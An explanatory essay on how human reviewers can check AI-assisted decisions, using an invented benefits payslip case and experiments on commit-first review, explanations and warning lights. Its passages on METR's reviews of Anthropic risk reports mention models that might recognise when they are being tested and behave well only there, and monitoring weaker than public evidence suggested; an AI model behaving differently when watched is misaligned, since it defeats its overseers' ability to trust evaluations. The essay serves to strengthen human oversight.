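Setting the conversion formula equal to £1,000 and solving for the number of weeks gives 5.4 weeks. The reviewer can see that the pay period matters without suspecting anything about this payslip. But a misspelled employer's name can go to the bottom of the list unless it raises doubt about whose payslip it is.

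The reviewer should start with the claims that could reverse the decision and are most likely to be wrong. The office uses the same limit in every case, so someone would probably have noticed a mistake in it by now. But pay periods vary between employers, and a person or a machine can easily misread them.

Reviewers can get the ranking wrong by putting the easiest checks first, or by relying on the AI's confidence, which may be high because the AI did not account for the possibility that the payslip covers more than a month. They can also miss errors that matter only in combination. Suppose the payslip covered five weeks and the £1,240 included £100 of refunded expenses. Correcting only the period gives £1,075 a month and correcting only the expenses gives £1,140, both still over the limit. Correcting both gives £988, and the claimant keeps the benefit. When the margin is small, the reviewer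 should recalculate with all plausible corrections together.

### 3. Trace the important claims to their sources

For each claim near the top of the list, the reviewer opens the original document and finds the part that supports or contradicts it. In the benefit case, the reviewer opens the payslip, reads the dates and writes, "Payslip, pay period June 1 to July 12, gross pay £1,240."

The AI's summary is no substitute for the file itself. If the AI mistook a six-week payslip for a monthly one, its summary and draft letter will both give monthly earnings of £1,240, and its recommendation will rest on the same mistake. The three will agree whether the decision is right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that it is right. Asking the AI whether it is sure, or giving its summary to a second AI system, has much the same weakness. A second system that read the payslip itself would be a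 better check, though it might also misread the unusual layout.

Summaries written by people need the same treatment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic's summary of a survey had counted a missing response as a negative one. Readers could not have discovered this from the summary. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence from outside the report gave the conclusion better support.

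Citations help only if the reviewer reads what they point to. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call it "legitimacy laundering" when cited documents lend authority to a conclusion they do not justify. They recommend that AI systems show the exact passages they used, separate evidence from inference, date the material and point out conflicting sources. Their perspective piece has no new data, but the benefit case shows why the advice is sensible. If the AI had separated evidence from inference, it would have listed "£1,240" as evidence and "per month" as inference, and the reviewer would have known where to look. Even an exact passage can mislead, because a genuine image cropped to the pay line leaves out the dates at the top of the page.

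This step most often fails when a reviewer opens the right document, finds the number the AI quoted and stops. The reviewer has then confirmed the amount, but not that the claimant earned it in one month.

The payslip can also be wrong, since it is only the employer's account of what the claimant earned. The reviewer can compare it with a bank statement, which comes from a different organization and is unlikely to contain the same mistake.

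In *Don't Trust. Verify*, Rochia (2026), a former compliance officer in France's public finance administration, argues that reviewers should go beyond tracing and examine the process that produced an AI output, including its assumptions and the conclusions that the vendor's settings prevented the AI from reaching. The article describes an organization that approves an AI-written summary of a regulation and acts on it. Weeks later, someone challenges the decision, and nobody can reconstruct how the AI arrived at its interpretation.

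As Rochia acknowledges, most AI outputs do not contain enough information for this kind of check. The benefits reviewer can still work out the right answer from the payslip and the rule. An organization that wanted to defend its reading of a regulation could likewise go back to the text and write down its own reasons. An AI system's prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will default within two years, is much harder to verify because no document in the file contains the answer. The reviewer can confirm that the inputs are correct but has to record that nobody checked how the system got from the inputs to the score.

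### Separate appraisals at the University of Glasgow

An organization can make the check more independent by having someone do the whole assessment without the AI. In a project at the University of Glasgow, a person and an AI system appraise research studies separately, and a person then settles the differences. Appraising a study means judging how far readers can trust its methods, for example by checking whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random or how many dropped out.

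Researchers who review medical evidence worked in pairs long before AI. Cochrane, an international network that publishes such reviews, expects at least two people to assess each study's risk of bias independently and to agree in advance on how to resolve disagreements. In the Glasgow arrangement, the AI replaces one of the two reviewers. The other reviewer cannot simply repeat the AI's answer. Commit-first review applies the same idea by having the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the AI's advice.

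The main weakness of separate appraisal is that nobody takes a second look when the two appraisers agree. Suppose the person and the AI each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions incorrectly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18% of the questions, and someone will look at those again. They will both give the same wrong answer on another 1%, and those mistakes will go through unchecked.

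Now suppose both find the same questions difficult, and the person also gets wrong half of the questions the AI gets wrong. They will disagree on only 10% of the questions and both be wrong on 5%. The second pair looks more reliable because it agrees more often, but it misses five times as many shared errors. An organization can find out which situation it is in by having a third person recheck a random sample of the answers on which the appraisers agreed.

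In a benefits office, a second caseworker working from the payslip would arrive at £896 and see that the AI had a different figure. Doing this for every case would take at least as much staff time as having no AI, so it makes most sense when a mistake would be very harmful.

### 4. Look for evidence that would defeat the decision

The reviewer next asks what evidence would show that the decision is wrong, and where that evidence would be. By now, the benefits reviewer believes the claimant should keep the benefit, so has to try to disprove that conclusion as well as the AI's. The claimant might have a second job. The employer might have issued another payslip for part of the same period. Or the claimant might have earned most of the £1,240 in the last four weeks, which matters if the rule uses actual monthly earnings rather than an average.

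Real benefit systems have made mistakes over the timing of earnings in both directions. *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), a case in the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, concerned claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Their employers sometimes paid their monthly wages early because payday fell on a weekend or a holiday. The system then counted two months' wages in one assessment period and none in the next. The court held that the government's failure to provide for such cases was irrational.

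Australia's "Robodebt" scheme averaged people's annual income evenly across the year and demanded repayments from people whose earnings had gone up and down. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A reviewer who corrects the AI's figure to £896 is also averaging, and should confirm that the office's rule allows it, as it does in the invented case.

The reviewer should record where they looked, even if they found nothing. "No contrary evidence" could describe an hour's search or none at all. A better entry would be "Checked June and July bank statements and last three payslips; found one employer and no other wages." A search also proves little if it could not have found the evidence. If the AI selected the documents in the file, the reviewer should look at something it did not select, or ask the claimant.

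### 5. Explain the decision back

The reviewer closes the AI's summary and states in their own words what the decision is based on and what would change it. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly recommend that high-stakes systems include a "decision justification" field that the human operator completes in their own words.

For the benefit case, a good explanation might be: "The claimant earned £1,240 in six weeks, which comes to about £896 a month. That is under the £1,000 limit, so the benefit continues. Other earnings of more than about £104 a month would change this." A colleague who had never seen the AI's recommendation could check that explanation against the payslip with a calculator.

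"The claimant's monthly earnings exceed the permitted limit" is a poor explanation for stopping the benefit, because the reviewer could have written it without opening the file and it omits what would change the decision. Asking the reviewer what would change it may expose the gap in their understanding, since they can't work out how much less the claimant would need to earn without knowing what period the pay covers. Explain-back becomes worthless if the office lets reviewers simply approve an explanation drafted by the AI. It can also fail when a reviewer fluently explains a mistaken belief, so it cannot replace tracing.

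### 6. Sign, refuse or escalate

A reviewer can sign once they have traced every claim the decision depends on and found nothing that defeats the decision. If one of those claims is false, they refuse to sign. If they lack the evidence or authority to settle a claim, they escalate the case to someone who can settle it.

In the benefit case, the reviewer refuses the AI's recommendation and might write:

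> I reject the recommendation to stop this benefit. The payslip covers June 1 to July 12, so monthly earnings are about £896, below the £1,000 limit. I checked the payslip, the conversion rule and the June and July bank statements. I did not contact the employer or look for cash earnings.

The next person can see from the last sentence what remains unknown. If the claimant's employer later reports a different figure, the office can see that nobody had asked. If the reviewer had written only "reviewed and refused", colleagues would have to guess whether anyone had asked.

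Reviewers could abuse this by listing so many exceptions that the signature no longer means anything. Someone who signs off on stopping the benefit but notes that they did not check the pay period has not vouched for anything useful, because the decision depends on the pay period. Cash earnings are different because nothing in the file suggests there were any, and the office should not stop a benefit over a mere possibility.

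If the payslip had no dates on it, the reviewer could not confidently sign or refuse. They should then escalate the case with a specific question, such as "What period does this payslip cover?", and say who could answer it. If they write only "please advise", the next person has to start again. The office should keep paying in the meantime, because an overpayment is easier to correct than an eviction.

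### METR's bounded attestation

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how to sign for a conclusion without claiming too much. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that Anthropic was right.

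They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the same opinion may not hold for a more capable successor. The benefits reviewer's finding is similarly temporary, since the claimant's next payslip could change it.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader therefore learns that METR agreed with the conclusion, why it agreed, and how it could be wrong.

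METR also disclosed that its review was "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

The review is a good model for the last step of a walkthrough but a weaker one for the tracing step. METR worked only from the company's own account, so it could test whether the argument was coherent but had little chance to discover whether the account was accurate. METR says this openly, which keeps readers from mistaking the review for a full investigation but does not make it more independent.

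METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), covers the risk that AI could dangerously speed up research and development. Anthropic gave METR greater access this time, sharing a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A form with only an "agree" box could not have recorded that disagreement.

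METR had more access, but it discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence, but the table shows them how much of METR's conclusion they have to take on trust.

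A specific doubt is also more useful to the next reviewer than a general warning. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage. METR's main doubt was that the model may have recognized when it was being tested, which would make its good behavior there less reassuring. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Anyone reviewing the next report knows to look for evidence on that point.

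### How deep the check should go

A benefits office could not give every case the attention that METR gave Anthropic, and it doesn't need to. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest three levels for AI systems that take actions. Low-risk actions can be automatic, medium-risk actions need a person to confirm them with the evidence on the screen, and high-risk actions need verification through an independent channel. In the benefit case, a change to a letter's font could be automatic. A small change in the benefit amount might need a reviewer to look at the payslip. Stopping the benefit would justify the full walkthrough, and if the claimant could lose their home, a second caseworker could calculate the earnings separately.

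A check is worth making when *p* × *c* × *h* is greater than *k*. Here *p* is the chance that a claim is wrong in a way that reverses the decision, *c* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *h* is the harm the check would prevent, and *k* is the value of the time the check takes.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the benefit is worth £400 a month and a claimant who wrongly loses it needs three months to get it back, a loss of £1,200. Opening the payslip and reading the dates takes four minutes, or £2 of a reviewer's time at £30 an hour. The check saves more than it costs if it prevents a wrongful stop in more than one case in 600. This calculation leaves out missed rent and distress, which would strengthen the case for checking.

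The office can save time by checking shared information once. The £1,000 limit and the conversion rule are the same for every claimant, so one person can verify them, record the date and repeat the check when the rules change. Reviewers then have more time for details specific to each claimant, such as the pay period. The shared check needs extra care because a mistake in it would affect every claimant.

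A reviewer with little time can trace each document less far or search less widely for contrary evidence. But if the decision is serious enough to need a signature, the reviewer should still trace every claim that could easily reverse it. The office should set the depth of the check by what the claimant could lose. If it used the AI's confidence instead, a system that confidently misread a six-week payslip as monthly could send the case for the lightest check.

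## When the reviewer sees the AI's advice, and what comes with it

In the benefit case, a reviewer who has already read the AI's figure of £1,240 might find it on the payslip and look no further. A reviewer who opens the payslip before seeing the AI's recommendation has to work out the monthly earnings themselves, which requires reading the dates.

Psychologists call the first reviewer's problem anchoring. People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay too close to it, even when they have the evidence to reject it. Commit-first review is meant to prevent this by hiding the AI's advice until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, which they can revise after seeing the advice. If the two answers differ, the reviewer has a reason to look again. A colleague can also check the record later to see what the reviewer originally thought.

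This takes less work than having a second person appraise the case separately, because the reviewer who made the first judgment also settles the disagreement. But reviewers can settle it badly, as a recent experiment with doctors showed.

### Early support from a meal-planning task

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provided early support for commit-first review. The researchers showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI gave advice, but it picked out the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

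Each participant worked under two of several arrangements. One arrangement provided no AI. Others showed the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. The rest used what the researchers call cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on the AI. In these, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
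|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right despite bad advice, but they still fell short of the 49% they would have managed with no AI. It also made almost no difference to the overall score, so people must have done worse when the advice was good. Since one recommendation in four was wrong, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on good advice from about 72% to about 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off in these results. Forcing is worthwhile where following bad advice does far more harm than ignoring good advice, but not where the two are about equally bad.

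The experiment offers limited support for commit-first review in particular, because the percentages pool all three forcing designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them. A 30-second delay may have worked just as well as recording an answer. Participants also gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so reviewers who can choose their own screen will probably choose the less safe one. When the researchers scored the whole task, including the choice of a replacement, forcing significantly improved performance on bad advice only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

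### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A much harder test came in November 2026, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

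Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the advice and answered again. Both groups could replay the recording as often as they liked.

The researchers had edited the AI's answers to simulate a malfunction. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

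Participants' accuracy after seeing the advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The unaided answers of the commit-first group did not get significantly worse, so a decline in participants' own hearing does not explain the drop. From the second block onward, people with the AI did worse than people without it. Even in the first block, when the AI was working well, participants scored less than the 90% they would have scored by copying its answers.

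Only six of the 48 people mentioned afterward, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

Commit-first review did not help. In the last block, participants who had committed first got 125 of 240 answers right (52%), about the same as random guessing, while those who saw the advice first got 155 of 240 right (65%). There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every mistake matched the AI's advice, whether the participant had followed it or made the same error independently.

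The experiment gives good reason to doubt that committing first protects people from a failing AI, but only weak evidence that it makes doctors worse. The two groups' accuracy changed differently across the blocks, in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction. But over the whole experiment, the groups did not differ significantly. Individual scores also varied widely, and a 95% interval calculated from the published averages and standard deviations puts the gap in the last block between about −2 and 27 percentage points.

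### Why the doctors gave way

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants gave up right answers they had already reached because they lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. In the commit-first group, confidence in the unaided first answers had dropped significantly by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth block. Participants had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign of their own weakness.

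The authors call this tentative, with good reason. On five-point scales, confidence fell from 3.39 to 3.04 after the advice and trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03, nearly the same amount. Participants also rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only on every fifth, and the trust ratings varied far more from person to person. A drop of the same size is therefore easier to detect in confidence, which could make it look as though confidence fell first.

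Still, some arithmetic shows why the claimed accuracy could matter so much. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If the two disagree about a heart sound, exactly one of them is right:

- AI right, doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192
- Doctor right, AI wrong: 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032

At 96% accuracy, the AI is six times as likely as the doctor to be right when they disagree, so a doctor who believes that figure has good reason to defer. But if the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the two products are 0.10 (only the AI is right) and 0.40 (only the doctor is right), making the doctor four times as likely to be right. Committing to a judgment first reveals the disagreement but does not show the doctor which of these situations they are in.

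Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found a similar dependence on trust among doctors diagnosing synthetic patients from lists of symptoms. All participants in their experiments gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Doctors who initially disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust in the AI was high and 8% of the time when it was lower. But when their trust was low, doctors also rejected 68% of the correct AI diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise.

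These doctors learned the right answer after every case, which gave them a chance to adjust their trust in the AI's advice. Few working reviewers get that feedback. A benefits officer may never hear that a refusal was wrong unless the claimant appeals, and a doctor may wait months to learn what a patient had.

Srinivasan and Thomason improved decisions by having the AI give reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses also helped people who trusted the AI too much, but not those who trusted it too little. But the software had to know how much each person trusted the AI, so the researchers asked after every case. Their estimates of trust from people's behavior were not accurate enough to use.

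Some of the limits that Schlicker and colleagues state for their experiment suggest that an AI's mistakes might be easier to catch in practice, while others suggest they might be harder to catch. More than a third of the participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information, which might have helped them catch the AI's mistakes. The AI's decline was fast, always came in the same order and ended in total failure, while a real malfunction might be subtler and harder to notice. Fatigue and time pressure would also make the task harder. Schlicker and colleagues cannot tell whether the wrong advice or the mismatched pictures did more damage in the last block.

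Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice still has one benefit, because it records how often doctors disagree with the AI. In the example above, a doctor should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 22% of recordings, and with a 50% accurate one on half of them. A single doctor might attribute a run of disagreements to chance, but a hospital that pools all its doctors' first answers could spot such a drop in accuracy within days.

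### When explanations help

Giving reviewers an explanation to examine along with the AI's answer does not ensure that they notice when the answer is wrong. The participants in the meal experiment who scored 8% on bad advice had an explanation on the screen every time.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, an AI says there is a way through a maze. A person can check this only by solving the maze, unless the AI also draws the path. Then the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations in research don't allow this kind of check. For example, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list age and prior arrests as the most important factors. The list describes how the software reached its prediction,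 but nobody can use it to find out whether this defendant will reoffend.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier research. People working with the AI clearly outperformed both the AI alone and people alone in five of them, and those were the five in which the explanation allowed verification. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were already known, so the table illustrates their theory better than it tests it.

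Vasconcelos and colleagues ran a more direct test, using mazes with four exits. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of agreeing, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier. In their first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of three sizes with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's choice of exit, and others also saw its path highlighted.

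The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where checking the AI's answer without it took a lot of work. It made no difference in the smallest ones, which people could easily solve by themselves. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium-sized mazes too, but it didn't, so an explanation apparently has to save people a lot of work to reduce overreliance. In further experiments, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned them more money.

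Mazes are a favorable case because a wrong path visibly runs through a wall. An AI that misreads a six-week payslip as monthly can write a fluent paragraph with no visible fault. An image of the payslip with the dates and pay side by side works much more like the highlighted path, because the reviewer can see the error in seconds.

### When explanations persuade

A field experiment led from Harvard Business School shows what can happen when an explanation gives reasons but little to check. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, and asked 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 real entries to a health equity competition. Evaluators either worked alone, saw pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or saw the same recommendations with a written rationale.

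Three of the five criteria were largely factual, such as whether the applicants had built a prototype. The other two called for an opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. When the AI recommended failing an entry on a factual criterion, evaluators became about 20 percentage points more likely to reject it, with or without the rationale. On the criteria that called for an opinion, the rationale mattered:

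| AI recommended failing the entry on a subjective criterion | Evaluators who rejected it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators working alone | 24% |
| With a bare recommendation | 44% |
| With a recommendation and a rationale | 56% |

Experts were no more resistant than the other evaluators, and the evidence suggests that the extra rejections were not good ones. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study, reports that rationales increased compliance without improving the quality of decisions over bare recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a further revision, which blames the narratives for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification." The versions disagree about whether evaluators with rationales still did better than those with no AI, but they agree that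 the rationales added nothing useful to the bare recommendations.

This fits the theory about checking better than it first appears to. A rationale for failing a weak entry on quality gives the evaluator an argument but no fact to settle the matter, so checking it takes as much work as judging the entry from scratch. The evaluators also had a timer counting down from two and a half minutes. Reading a rationale of about 200 words could take most of a minute that they would otherwise have spent on the application.

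On the factual criteria, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule the AI's recommendation to reject, especially if they were shown its rationale. Perhaps the rationale gave them a specific statement to look up. But clicks are a rough measure of effort, and people who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more in search of support. Overall, the rationales did not make evaluators defer less to the AI on factual questions, which counts against the idea that a written reason prompts people to check it.

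In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who planned hospital shifts liked having explanations, and several said that explanations made them more willing to act on the AI's advice. But eye tracking showed them looking more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge, and the explanations did not change how much of the advice they accepted. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied somewhat more on the AI when it gave narrative explanations, but their accuracy did not change substantially, however persuasive the text was.

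Expertise gives some protection, though the findings are mixed. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% with the bare answer and by 21.1% with a written explanation. Physicians resisted the explanations better. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanation and the bare answer, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the explanation. Knowing when to be unsure can help a reviewer decide whether to sign or escalate.

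Another reason to show explanations, largely separate from accuracy, is that they can expose discrimination. In a lending experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), some explanations revealed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers, and participants who saw this were more likely to overrule it. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An organization that relies on explanations to expose discrimination should not make viewing them optional.

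A bolder design drops the recommendation and shows only evidence. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), this made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but the share of good AI answers they failed to use rose from about 18% to 41%. Letting people compare the evidence for several possible answers lowered that share to 24%. A benefits office could adapt this by listing the evidence for stopping a payment and for continuing it, without recommending either.

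### Warning lights

Another approach is to tell reviewers how far to trust each recommendation. In a randomized trial published in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the recommendations for three of the cases.

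Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings, and the display showed their average. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

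That is a useful gain for so little effort, and it came on top of whatever the physicians' AI training had already achieved. The interval is wide, though, and includes benefits too small to matter much. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case-specific warning together, so we can't tell which one helped. Their effects could easily differ. The 96% figure in the heart-sound experiment was also accuracy information, and it may have made things worse once it was out of date, whereas a case-specific warning at least directs the reviewer to the case in question.

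Reviewers may come to depend on the light instead of the AI. The published results don't show whether this happens, because they don't separate cases where the light was right from cases where it was misleading. But there is reason to expect some reliance to shift to the light. The breast-screening readers who overlooked more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked took the missing mark as reassurance, and a green light is more explicit reassurance.

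Whether the transfer does net harm depends on how often the light is right. Let *s* be the share of wrong recommendations that get a red light, *r* the share of those that the reviewer then catches, and *g* the share the reviewer catches when the light is green. If the reviewer would catch a share *b* with no light at all, the light reduces the number of missed errors when:

*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *g* > *b*

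Suppose reviewers catch 40% of wrong recommendations without a light, 80% under a red light and only 10% under a green one. The light then helps if it turns red for more than about 43% of wrong recommendations. If it turns red for 70%, reviewers catch 59 of every 100, compared with 40 without the light. But 27 of the 41 they miss have a green light, so most of the remaining mistakes look safe.

Those 27 could be the worst ones to miss. If the models behind the light were trained on much the same text as the AI they are rating, they may make the same mistakes. Choosing models from different families, as the researchers did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A light based on something other than another model's rating, such as a warning that a payslip covers an unusual number of weeks, would be less likely to repeat the AI's mistake. Before relying on any of these lights, an organization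 should give reviewers some wrong recommendations marked green and count how many they catch.

### Choosing for the task

When a reviewer can check a fact against a document, the evidence supports displays that link straight to the source and show enough of the page to give context. Polished justifications are at best a distraction here. It also makes sense for the reviewer to work out the key figure before seeing the AI's. No experiment described here tests commit-first review on this kind of paperwork, but the reviewer has to do the calculation anyway, so changing the order adds very little work.

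Reviewers need more protection from the AI's prose on questions of judgment, such as whether a cover letter is persuasive. The Harvard-led experiment is a good reason to leave out the written rationale, or at least to hold it back until the reviewer has recorded an opinion. Several of MIT Solve's screeners proposed something similar when Lane and colleagues interviewed them, although the study did not test it.

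Reviewers who read scans or listen to hearts need a recent figure for the AI's accuracy on similar cases, rather than one from the original validation, in addition to committing to their own answer first. If the reviewer and the AI still disagree and the stakes are high, a second person could look at the case without knowing which answer came from the AI. This would prevent the AI's authority from influencing the comparison, but whether it works hasn't been tested. If the AI is much more accurate than the available reviewers and its mistakes do little harm, showing its advice first may be better, because reviewers who judge independently will sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones.

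A warning light may help with predictions, such as the risk that a borrower will default, provided the organization knows how many bad forecasts the light fails to flag. The reviewer can still form a view before seeing the AI's, but should not treat agreement between the two as proof that the forecast is right.

Where reviewers record an answer before seeing the AI's advice, the form should keep that answer, and anyone who changes it should name the evidence that changed their mind. For example, a reviewer might write, "The period on the payslip is six weeks, and I had read it as four." If their only reason is that the AI disagreed, they should check the payslip again before changing the answer.

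## Checking that the reviewer understands the decision

A reviewer can record an answer, compare it with the AI's advice and sign without being able to explain why the decision is right. Asking "Do you understand this decision?" doesn't help much, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. Explain-back, the fifth step of the walkthrough, tests the reviewer's understanding directly.

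### Why people overrate their understanding

In 2002, the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth," in which people think they know how things work in far more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study, describes the original procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

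The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015) quotes the original paper as saying that warning people they would be tested made the drop smaller but did not remove it. Researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A loan officer may therefore judge quite accurately whether they know the steps for handling an application, yet overrate how well they understand why the software recommended refusing it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean either how to operate something or what its mechanism is, and people may answer the easier question. An officer who knows only how to use the software can therefore sincerely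 claim to know how it works.

Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion strongest when people could see the parts and work out the mechanism as they looked. Someone looking at a bicycle can follow the chain from the pedals to the wheel and think they already knew how it worked. An AI's explanation on the screen could easily have the same effect, so the reviewer should close it before explaining the decision.

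The drop in ratings is an imprecise measure of what someone fails to understand. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also exposed people's illusion of understanding unrelated things. Trying to explain seems to make people more modest in general. An organization should therefore grade the explanation itself and give little weight to how confident the reviewer feels afterward.

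### Felt understanding and AI help

Fluent help from AI can leave people feeling that they understand more than they do. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots. The first gave full answers in the usual way. The second also gave answers, but then asked participants to explain them in their own words and commented on the explanations. The third raised counterarguments, and the fourth gave hints.

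The students used the chatbot to learn a university-level concept. They then rated their own understanding and answered an open question, and a researcher marked their answers against a scheme set in advance.

| Chatbot | Felt understanding (out of 5) | Marked understanding (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.65 | 1.90 |
| Explain-back | 4.32 | 2.36 |

Users of the standard chatbot felt they understood the concept very well but earned 63% of the marks. The explain-back group earned 79% and rated their understanding lower. If the five-point rating is converted to a scale from 0 to 100%, the gap between self-ratings and marks is about 28 points for the standard chatbot and 4 points for explain-back. This comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things.

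The evidence that explain-back improved learning is weaker. Its advantage over the standard chatbot was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, either on the concept or on a puzzle about weighing coins. Hints did better on the puzzle, raising marks by a statistically significant 45%. The three experimental chatbots also gave shorter answers and offered quizzes and summaries that the standard one lacked, which may explain some of the results. All four groups used AI, so the experiment can't show how people would have rated themselves without it.

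The study also leaves unclear how long explain-back takes. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that the explain-back group finished the first task sooner, but the signs in their statistical results indicate that it took longer. One participant in that group said they scrolled up to the chatbot's answer when asked to explain it. Rereading the answer is a reasonable way to study, but it makes the explanation a poor test of what the student understood.

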